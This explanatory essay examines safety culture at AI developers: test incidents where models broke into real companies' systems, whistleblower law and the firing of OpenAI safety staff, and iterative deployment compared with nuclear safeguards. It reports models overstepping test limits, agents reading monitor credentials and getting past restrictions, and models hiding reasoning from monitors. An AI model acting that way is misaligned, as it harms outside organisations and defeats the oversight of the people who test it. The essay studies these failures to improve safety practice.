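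Meta disclosed a similar incident on 6 August. In a brief statement, it said that one of its models had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing*, 2026). *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (Moon, 2026) reported that Meta attributed the incident to a mistake by its evaluation partner.

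Claude models broke into real systems four times during tests built by a single partner. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic said they had internet access because of a misunderstanding with the partner, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Irregular told Sabin that the security issues behind the Gemini incident had also caused the incidents at other developers. An unnamed source added that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so they had different expectations of how the tests would run.

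This was a common-cause failure across an industry. Competing companies, each with its own safety team, all depended on one contractor to keep their models off the internet. BP had a related problem when its new safety system did not cover the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that another company owned.

Checking whether a test computer can reach the internet takes very little time, so the effort involved is a poor explanation for the open connection. Hurry may explain why nobody checked, but no public document shows that staff were rushed. The developers could also have discovered the intrusions by reading their own records. One of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January, and the company didn't find it until August.

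Irregular says it has fixed the known problems. Google contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Anthropic built a tool that watches for a model trying to escape a test or unexpectedly reaching the internet. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the tool blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Different owners, similar gaps

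If the pursuit of profit were the main cause, these failures should be concentrated at the most commercial companies. They are not:

| Failure | Who controlled the developer | Evidence that speed or revenue contributed |
|---|---|---|
| **Uber test car, 2018** | Private investors | Press reports of deadlines, and an ignored warning |
| **ChatGPT's flattery, 2025** | A non-profit board that oversaw a commercial company | User figures outweighed testers' doubts |
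| **Grok's posts, 2025** | Elon Musk | Only the timing of a launch |
| **Claude on real websites, 2026** | Private investors, with a legal commitment to public benefit | None so far |
| **Gemini's intrusions, 2026** | A company listed on the stock market | None so far |
| **Meta's intrusion, 2026** | A listed company under its founder's control | None so far |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models and sells nothing, had a similar problem. It gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

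The institute had no product to launch, so the desire for revenue can't explain its choice. It may have felt indirect pressure, because testers have to keep up with models that companies release every few months. A simpler explanation is that testers everywhere underestimated how far the latest models would go to complete a task. Leaving a model online during a test had been fairly harmless for years, so it was easy to assume that it still was.

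The testing incidents are therefore stronger evidence of error and poor oversight than of commercial pressure. They are also less independent than they look, because several of the companies used the same contractor, and one misconfiguration accounts for much of the resemblance between the incidents. If six companies had each made the same mistake separately, that would suggest a common pressure or a shared culture.

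The Uber and ChatGPT cases are better evidence about commercial pressure than the police tip, because in both cases somebody raised a concern and the company went ahead anyway. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have foreseen the police tip. But we can't tell from two notorious cases how often companies overrule a warning.

The strongest pattern is that companies collected evidence of danger but did not examine it. Uber had its camera footage, Anthropic had its transcripts, and OpenAI had the reasoning of the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Recording is cheap and automatic, whereas reviewing the records takes staff or computing power and produces nothing to sell. A company in a hurry would probably neglect review first, but a well-meaning company that had never suffered a serious incident might do the same.

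Comparing the same company at different times would provide better evidence. Commercial pressure would be a convincing explanation if monitoring lapsed mainly in the weeks before a launch, or if staff delayed reviews until after one, but much less convincing if lapses were just as common in quiet months. Developers have the records to make this comparison, but none has published one.

### Why the most open company can look the worst

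Comparisons between AI developers depend heavily on what each one chooses to publish. Nobody could hide Herzberg's death, and millions of people could see what ChatGPT and Grok were writing. But the public learns of an intrusion during a private test only if somebody detects it and discloses it, or if a journalist finds out.

In a made-up example, one developer has ten incidents in a year, finds nine of them and publishes all nine. A rival has 30, finds ten and publishes three. The first developer appears to have three times as many incidents as its rival, when it really has a third as many.

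The number of intrusions a developer knows about depends on how thoroughly it searches for them, and a developer that had never searched could truthfully say that it knew of none. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs and found three intrusions, which it announced on 30 July. It later found a fourth in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this wider search found no further cases as serious as the first four.

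Companies also decide which incidents are worth disclosing. Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July, but Google confirmed the Gemini incidents only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google had not disclosed them because it regarded them as "mistaken identity" rather than misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Says Gemini Guessed Its Way Into Three Real Companies' Websites* (2026). That may be a fair description of the model's behaviour, but it is a poor reason not to disclose three break-ins, because other developers using similar tests needed to know about the weakness whatever its cause. NASA's Marshall center had similarly kept O-ring erosion out of the shuttle programme's records.

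Openness isn't proof of a good safety culture either. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and a company in that position can face legal trouble if it conceals a known problem. It also wrote its own account of the incidents and judged that they "had minimal real-world impact". Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight, welcomed the October disclosure but told TechCrunch that it showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic has taken some steps towards that by agreeing to share transcripts with METR, an independent research group that tests AI models, and publishing its October assessment of the British tests alongside a separate report from the institute.

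If customers and politicians hold every disclosure against the company that made it, developers have a reason to search less thoroughly for incidents. Sagan saw blame have a similar effect in the nuclear forces. It would be fairer to compare companies by how quickly they detected each incident, how soon they told the people affected, and what share of their records they had searched. Laws that require developers to report incidents can make it riskier to withhold some of them, but developers can't report incidents they haven't looked for.

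## Can staff who see a danger get it dealt with?

While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit in January 2003, NASA engineers asked through three routes for photographs of the wing that foam had struck. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, looked for someone with an official need for the pictures. When she found nobody, she dropped the matter without speaking to the engineers who had asked. One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed a colleague a printed copy but never sent the email. He later told investigators that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

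### Why warnings fail

The request for photographs failed partly because nobody was responsible for it. Managers expected serious worries to be submitted as formal requirements, but the engineers had sent their request through a channel that made it look optional.

Fear is a more familiar explanation for silence. The management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% could remember at least one important issue they had felt unable to raise with their bosses. Most often they feared that people would see them as troublemakers. Others thought speaking up would achieve nothing.

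Managers' incentives make this worse. Everyone can see what a company loses by delaying a launch, but nobody will know if the delay prevented an accident. A manager whose career depends on launching products on time therefore has a reason to thank a worried employee and do nothing about the concern, and few companies require managers to give a proper answer.

Fear among staff can give managers a false picture of how many mistakes are being made. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson of Harvard Business School studied medication errors in eight hospital nursing units. The better-run units had more errors on record, the opposite of what she expected. An assistant who did not know the figures then interviewed the staff, and found that nurses in some units talked openly about mistakes while those in others hid them for fear of blame. The better-run units were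 more willing to report errors, and probably didn't make more of them.

Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew the true number of errors. In a larger study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, published in 1999, Edmondson found that people learned more from mistakes in teams with "psychological safety", a shared belief that nobody will suffer for admitting an error or asking an awkward question. At a frontier developer, a shortage of internal complaints may therefore be a bad sign.

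### How aviation protects people who report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish them, to collect the reports instead. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has run since 1976, and works like this:

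1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA a report of something unsafe, including their own mistakes.
2. At least two experienced analysts read it, usually within three working days, and may telephone the reporter for details.
3. If the danger looks urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming the reporter.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that identifies the reporter, with a date stamp as proof of filing, and removes identifying details from its own copy.
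5. The anonymous version goes into a public database, and NASA publishes lessons in a monthly newsletter.

The FAA has promised not to use these reports to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it will still waive the fine or suspension for someone who filed within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and the person has a clean recent record. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

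People have sent the system around two million reports, which suggests they trust it. Denmark offers better evidence that protecting people who report leads to more reports. In 2001 it passed a law that made reporting confidential and free from punishment, and reports from its air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made reporting compulsory, so protection may not explain the whole increase.

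It is much harder to show that the reports prevent crashes. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft have also improved. After the Dulles crash, the FAA required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Because reporting is voluntary, a rise in reports about a problem may mean only that more people have heard of it. NASA has no power to make anyone act on an alert, so the system is better at reducing people's fear of reporting than at getting them a response.

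A similar system for AI would have trouble keeping people anonymous. Thousands of pilots might have written a report about a confusing runway sign, but perhaps a dozen people know about a particular model's strange behaviour in a test. Removing the author's name from a report about that behaviour would not hide who wrote it. An AI version would therefore depend more on a promise not to punish the author, and on someone with the power to enforce that promise.

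### OpenAI's critics in 2024

Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team that was supposed to receive a fifth of the company's computing power, resigned in May 2024. He wrote on X that OpenAI's "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

That month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticise it. People who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, gave up his claim to nearly $2 million rather than sign. OpenAI backed down after the publicity.

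In June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for protection for employees who went public after other routes had failed. Some OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that the company's agreements were illegal. Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) told its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter that the agreements might be stopping staff from talking to the government.

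Staff had also objected to the hurried testing of GPT-4o before its launch that May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful but denied cutting corners.

In another case that year, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, after he shared a planning document with outside researchers. He said the company had told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said that his security concerns had not led to it.

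### The dismissals of autumn 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which was investigating the break-in from outside. The third, Jasmine Wang, managed safety programmes. According to a letter the three later published, she coined the term "pacing" for slowing down the most advanced AI development so that safety can catch up. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for such a slowdown.

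On 8 October the three researchers published their four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, which argued that such abrupt dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. Each also described what OpenAI had told them:

- **Korbak** said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. Talking to METR, he pointed out, was his job.
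- **Balesni** said that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denied. He believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.
- **Wang** said that the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had received access for recruitment work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so.

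OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. It told NPR that each of the three had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader "strongly" agreed with their letter's recommendations, which included preserving the ability to monitor models and continuing to work with outside researchers.

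The company had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). At the time, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had examined the break-in alongside METR. Disappearing messages could hide a leak, but many people use them simply for privacy.

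*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three also denied telling the news site The Information about concerns that OpenAI's latest model was becoming harder to monitor. They worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to give METR less access. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluation.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true, since an employee can break a real rule and still be fired mainly because the company found them inconvenient. The best test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rules but had no involvement with safety or outside investigators. If it usually gave them a warning, the dismissals would look much more like retaliation. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to publish details about former employees, but that doesn't explain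 why, by Korbak's account, it gave him none.

Whoever is right, other staff know that colleagues who dealt with outside investigators lost their jobs, but not exactly what those colleagues did wrong, so the safest course is to avoid outside investigators. OpenAI could reduce this fear by explaining which kinds of conversation it forbids, without revealing anything personal about the three.

Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. They also asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that they complained that OpenAI's reply to an earlier inquiry in August had not mentioned the two employees who warned executives before the break-in.

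### Researchers and executives in November 2026

More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic told Mills (2026) that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios, 24 November). Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the danger was.

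OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. It also pointed out that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

Two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, but the companies have thousands of employees, and the most worried are probably the most likely to talk to a reporter. The sources were also predicting what executives would do, not describing a particular release that executives had forced through over staff objections.

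The two sides agree on more than the word "rift" suggests. Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued for pacing that development. They seem to disagree mainly about whether executives will act on these views when doing so becomes expensive. Public statements can't settle that, and delayed training runs are better evidence because they cost the company money.

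Mills's sources also said that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. If so, OpenAI's new chain-of-thought monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, and the company will depend more on employees who notice something odd and feel able to report it.

### What the law protects

No single American law covers all whistleblowers. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but in private companies it generally protects only people who report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Sayidali and colleagues note that this leaves a gap for AI, because many of the worst risks are not yet illegal. An employee who had told the government in June 2026 that OpenAI's test environment was unsafe might have had no protection.

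California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly fills this gap. Any employee can report a frontier developer to the authorities for breaking the law, for instance by making false statements about its safety work. Staff responsible for handling serious safety risks can also report a catastrophic danger even if nobody has broken a law. They may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. If they sue over retaliation and show that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

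Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the company must update the employee who made a report every month, and must tell the board about reports and its responses every quarter. Telling the board is valuable because it takes a warning past the managers responsible for a launch.

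The law still has large gaps:

- **High threshold:** A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. New York's whistleblower law covers a danger to even one person.
- **Few people:** It is unclear which employees count as responsible for safety risks. The law generally leaves out contractors, although developers often use them to test models.
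- **Weak penalties:** The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliating. Anthropic earned that much about every five seconds in the third quarter of 2026.
- **Uncertain compensation:** Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), from a law firm that advises employers, warns that employees can sue for damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* considers the law unclear on this point.

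Some of these gaps were deliberate. A panel convened by California's governor had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties, but San Francisco Public Press reports that the bill's sponsor accepted narrower terms in negotiations with industry. Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that legislators also removed protection for outside evaluators, so a developer can use a confidentiality agreement to stop them from warning a regulator.

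SB 53 might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers even if their account is correct. METR is a private research group, not one of the authorities to which the law lets employees report a catastrophic risk. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they could show that OpenAI punished them for raising concerns with their own managers.

Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to AI companies. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither by late August.

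Even a well-written law would need officials who understand the concerns staff bring to them. In a survey by Koch's own organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, every respondent from a frontier developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch do not say how many people responded, and people who answer a whistleblowing charity's survey may be unusually pessimistic.

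### Giving an objection formal standing

Whistleblower law mostly helps after a company has ignored or punished someone. Some organisations try to deal with objections earlier by making them part of the decision. After the space shuttle Columbia disaster, NASA adopted rules that let anyone who disagrees with an important decision dissent formally. Both sides write down the facts and their positions and present them together to the next level of management. The dissenter can appeal as far as the head of the agency, and the programme keeps a record of the outcome.

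In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might still break off its fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and they did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery returned safely, though that doesn't prove Griffin was right. But he knew their objections when he overruled them, whereas the senior officials who approved Challenger's launch had never heard that its engineers objected.

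The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further by letting an employee who disagrees with one of its technical positions demand a review by a panel that had no part in the original decision. The employee can suggest candidates for one of the panel's seats. The panel writes a report, and a senior official then gives a written decision, which the employee can appeal.

An AI developer could adopt the same basic steps. A tester's written objection would go into the file that executives read before approving a release or restarting a test. A named manager would have to answer it in writing, with evidence, by a deadline. If the tester still disagreed, the objection would go to someone whose pay and promotion did not depend on the launch. Under a rule like this, someone at OpenAI would have had to explain in June 2026 why it was safe to let agents with an unauthorised message board continue.

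Companies have good reasons to be wary of giving dissenters too much power. Dissenters who disclose how a developer monitors its models could help a thief, or help a rival copy years of work. They can also be badly wrong, and developers would get little done if every mistaken belief could halt a project. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and published his conversations with it. Google said it had reviewed his claims and found them baseless, and most experts agreed. The company dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules.

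But a right to a written answer would not let staff stop a project or publish secrets. Internal reviewers can already see confidential material, and regulators handle trade secrets in many industries. Reviewing mistaken objections would also cost little. If a developer received 200 objections a year and each took a reviewer two days, the work would require about two full-time employees. Even if only one of those 200 objections prevented an accident like the Hugging Face break-in, the reviewers would probably be worth their salaries.

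A more serious problem is that people can follow the procedure without dealing with the danger, as Thiokol did when it asked to close the O-ring problem before anyone had fixed the joint. The people under pressure to launch should therefore not decide when an objection is closed.

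## Can AI developers keep learning by trial and error?

OpenAI releases models in steps and improves its safeguards in response to problems, a method it calls iterative deployment. In October 2026 David Robinson, who had overseen the company's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned and argued that this method had become too dangerous. The dispute also concerns other frontier developers, since all of them learn partly from their mistakes.

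### OpenAI's case for releasing early

In 2019 OpenAI initially withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* now treats this as excessive caution, which made sense only if AI would become powerful in one sudden leap. The company now expects steady progress through a series of increasingly useful systems, and it argues that the way to make the next system safe is therefore to learn from the current one.

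Some problems appear only when many people use a model. When OpenAI began giving outside developers access to GPT-3 in June 2020, it had prepared for dangers such as misleading political content. In a later review, OpenAI described misuse that had featured much less in its plans, including spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

More planning would not have caught every problem. Cook, a physician who studied accidents, observes in his short treatise *How Complex Systems Fail* that before an accident it is difficult to see how any one small fault might contribute to it.

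Early releases also give other people time to prepare. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition lets the public and governments see what AI can do, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. If a developer worked in secret for years and then released a far more capable model, everyone would have to adjust at once.

OpenAI uses the same method inside the company. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on one problem for a long time. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then let some staff use it again. It concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". OpenAI published this on 20 July, the day its investigators found stolen Hugging Face passwords among its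 agents' files. This staff trial is a good reason to give a new model to a few people before giving it to many, but it doesn't show that releasing a model to the public is safe.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to the company's version of its history. He pointed out that it had released GPT-2 in stages, so it was already deploying models iteratively in 2019. Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought the new document favoured releasing a model unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that standard, anyone who wanted to delay a release would have to prove the danger.

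### Robinson's objection

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the drafting of its current safety framework. In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that trial and error "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures were growing as systems became more capable. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) has the longest English extracts from the essay.

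Robinson also argued that a developer might not get another try. According to 凤凰网, he cited Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. Christiano had written of a real risk that rapid progress would soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. Robinson reasoned that, if so, developers have to get things nearly right the first time.

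His main evidence was the Hugging Face break-in and what followed it. When another model got past OpenAI's strengthened restrictions during training, an alarm alerted staff, but the system failed to shut the model down automatically. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* reports that a person stopped the run two and a half hours later. That was less than half the time staff had taken in July, but well over the one hour OpenAI now aims for.

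The first of Robinson's two proposed remedies was to run AI companies like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning. He said he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

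The second was to develop better ways of making models behave safely when nobody is watching, before building much more capable models. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports his complaint that the industry has not even defined alignment, the goal of making AI respect human values. Models are getting better at recognising tests, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so afterwards.

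Some of this risk has little to do with when a company releases its models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a later launch date would not have prevented the attack. Robinson criticised a habit of rushing that affected research as well as products. He wrote that he and his colleagues were so busy "sprinting" that they seldom had time to consider big changes.

OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. "We pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down," its spokesman said, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The company had just cancelled a launch after a model failed the company's safety tests, which gave the claim some support. But OpenAI did not answer Robinson's point that trial and error makes some failures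 inevitable. It listed better security, monitoring and training, and much of that work responded to the summer's failures.

### How the losses add up

Whether Robinson is right depends on how fast the damage from a failure grows and how fast developers learn. Suppose a company builds four generations of a model, each with a 10% chance of a serious failure. A failure in the first generation would cost $1 billion, and each later one would cost ten times as much as the last. The expected loss is the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost:

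| Generation | Cost of a failure | Expected loss if the chance stays at 10% | If the chance halves each time | If the chance falls tenfold each time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| **2** | $10 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| **3** | $100 billion | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| **4** | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $12.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
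| **Total** | | $111.1 billion | $15.6 billion | $0.4 billion |

If the company learns nothing, the fourth generation accounts for 90% of the total. Even if the company halved the chance of failure with each generation, the expected loss would still grow fivefold each time. In general, if the loss from a failure grows by a factor *g* and the company multiplies the chance of failure by *r*, the expected loss changes by a factor of *gr*. It stops growing only if *r* is no more than 1/*g*, which here means cutting the chance of failure by at least 90% each time.

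OpenAI could use the same figures to defend its method. If a company could halve the chance of failure with each generation, but only by letting people use its models, withholding the first three would avoid about $3 billion in expected losses. But the company would then release the fourth with the original 10% chance of failure and an expected loss of $100 billion, far more than the $15.6 billion total from releasing all four. Trial and error is valuable while failures do little damage, provided that the lessons still apply to later models.

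Trial and error doesn't always reveal a fault before it causes serious harm. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found that an earlier machine, the Therac-20, had one of the same software faults. The fault had done no harm there because separate hardware prevented an overdose. Years of safe treatment with the Therac-20 had not alerted the manufacturer to the fault, and it removed the hardware protection from the Therac-25 and relied on software instead.

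A developer also has fewer failures to learn from as it improves. If the chance of a serious failure is one in 1,000, the company will probably not see one before it builds the next model, so it has to study near misses instead. Learning from an irreversible failure can't undo it, so trial and error can reduce the risk of such a failure only if milder failures with the same causes happen first.

Nobody has measured how the damage from AI failures grows, so a tenfold increase per generation is only an assumption. The Hugging Face break-in did limited damage. More capable models could also be better at following instructions, which would make some failures rarer. Robinson's argument requires only that the worst possible damage is growing faster than developers are reducing its probability. That is plausible for agents that can break into computers, but much less plausible for problems with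 a chatbot's tone.

### Running a laboratory like a nuclear plant

Nuclear plants have at least two separate sets of emergency cooling equipment, so that one can fail without endangering the reactor. Keeping the sets separate is harder than buying them. In 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama started a fire while using a candle to look for air leaks. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled many safety systems at once because their cables ran close together. American regulators later required plants to keep such cables apart. An AI developer would similarly need a sandbox, a monitor and an emergency stop that did not depend on the same passwords or software. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents could read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, so the sandbox and the monitor were not fully independent.

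Tests at a nuclear plant follow a written procedure that sets the starting conditions and the point at which staff must stop. Before an unusual test, an American plant must assess in writing whether the test could undermine its safety case, the argument that the reactor is safe to run, and in some cases it needs the regulator's permission. Chernobyl's reactor exploded during a test that operators had continued even though the power was far below the planned level. A similar procedure for ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, could have required OpenAI to stop as soon as any agent reached the internet.

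Operators also follow conservative limits, which leave a margin between normal operation and danger. At a typical American plant, if one of two emergency cooling systems stops working, staff must repair it within 72 hours or begin shutting down the reactor. The rule applies even though the other system still works and nothing has gone wrong with the reactor itself, because the plant has lost its margin. An AI developer could set a similar deadline for repairing a broken monitor and require the test to stop if staff miss it, even if the agents seem to be behaving well.

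Finally, nuclear power companies help inspect one another's plants. After Three Mile Island, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends inspection teams that include experienced staff from other plants. Its reports are confidential, but its ratings affect what a company pays to insure a plant. The companies accept this partly because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. AI developers share a similar interest, but they compete much more directly, and a visiting engineer from Google could learn information at OpenAI worth billions of dollars.

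Emergency shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer in the two decades after Three Mile Island. Regulation also became stricter over that period, so inspection by other plants can't explain the whole decline.

### Are models too different from reactors?

Engineers can calculate when a reactor's fuel will overheat and set limits well below that point, but nobody can calculate how much more training will make a model dangerous. A developer can set a limit on a model's score on a hacking test, but the limit is less useful if the model recognises the test or has an ability that nobody thought to measure.

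A reactor's basic design also stays the same for decades, so a fault found at one plant can help engineers at similar plants for years, whereas AI developers replace their models every few months. OpenAI's agents also searched for flaws in the software around them, which a reactor core does not do to its containment building. People who contain AI agents therefore have to plan for an intelligent opponent, as a bank or an army does, as well as for the equipment failures that reactor designers worry about.

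Kroll and colleagues think such differences matter less than AI researchers suppose, and that AI is not so new that safety has to be reinvented. In their view, the conditions that precede disasters in other industries are already common in information technology. These include constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture in which nobody wants to hear bad news. A company can correct these conditions without understanding what happens inside a model.

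One of their examples is a system that American healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used the past cost of each patient's care to measure how ill the patient was. Because of wider inequalities, Black patients had lower healthcare costs than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated their needs. The developers had worried about bias but had not foreseen that their choice of measure would cause it. A sceptical colleague could have spotted the problem by asking what the costs measured.

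Their recommendations include senior safety posts, thorough self-examination after near misses, and rewards for "curmudgeons", who habitually look for faults. They also warn that companies can carry out safety procedures as a ritual. A developer could hire nuclear engineers and copy their forms but still ignore the problems recorded on them.

Kroll and colleagues support Robinson's first remedy but don't share the fear behind it. They think talk of an AI apocalypse distracts from the harm existing systems do. Like other studies of selected disasters, their study can't show how much safer an AI developer would become by avoiding the same mistakes.

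The analogy works best for the equipment and people around a model. Separate safeguards, written rules for when to stop, and deadlines for repairing a monitor would be useful even if nobody understood the model. The analogy helps least in deciding how capable a model can safely become, which is why Robinson wanted new science as well as nuclear discipline.

American nuclear regulators apply much lighter rules to small university research reactors than to power stations, because an accident at a research reactor would do far less damage. An AI developer could likewise keep using trial and error to improve a chatbot's style, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a flattering version of ChatGPT, while planning hacking tests much more strictly. But the developer must choose the rules before it knows everything a new model can do. It would be safer to base them on what the model could reach if it misbehaved,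 such as the internet or the company's own systems, because engineers can check that in advance.

### Preparing everyone else

Even a very careful developer will make mistakes, so some researchers want society to become better at withstanding them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe this resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, society may have time to strengthen its defences after a new ability appears and before it is widely used.

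*On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes the scientist Michael Nielsen comparing this approach to fire safety. Fire codes reduce the risk that one careless person will burn down a city by requiring safer building materials and regular inspections, rather than by making matches safe.

Hugging Face stopped the July attack, which offers some support for this approach. Hospitals might cope less well, but they can prepare by repairing known flaws and keeping offline copies of their records. These measures would also protect them from human criminals and from AI developers that ignore every safety rule.

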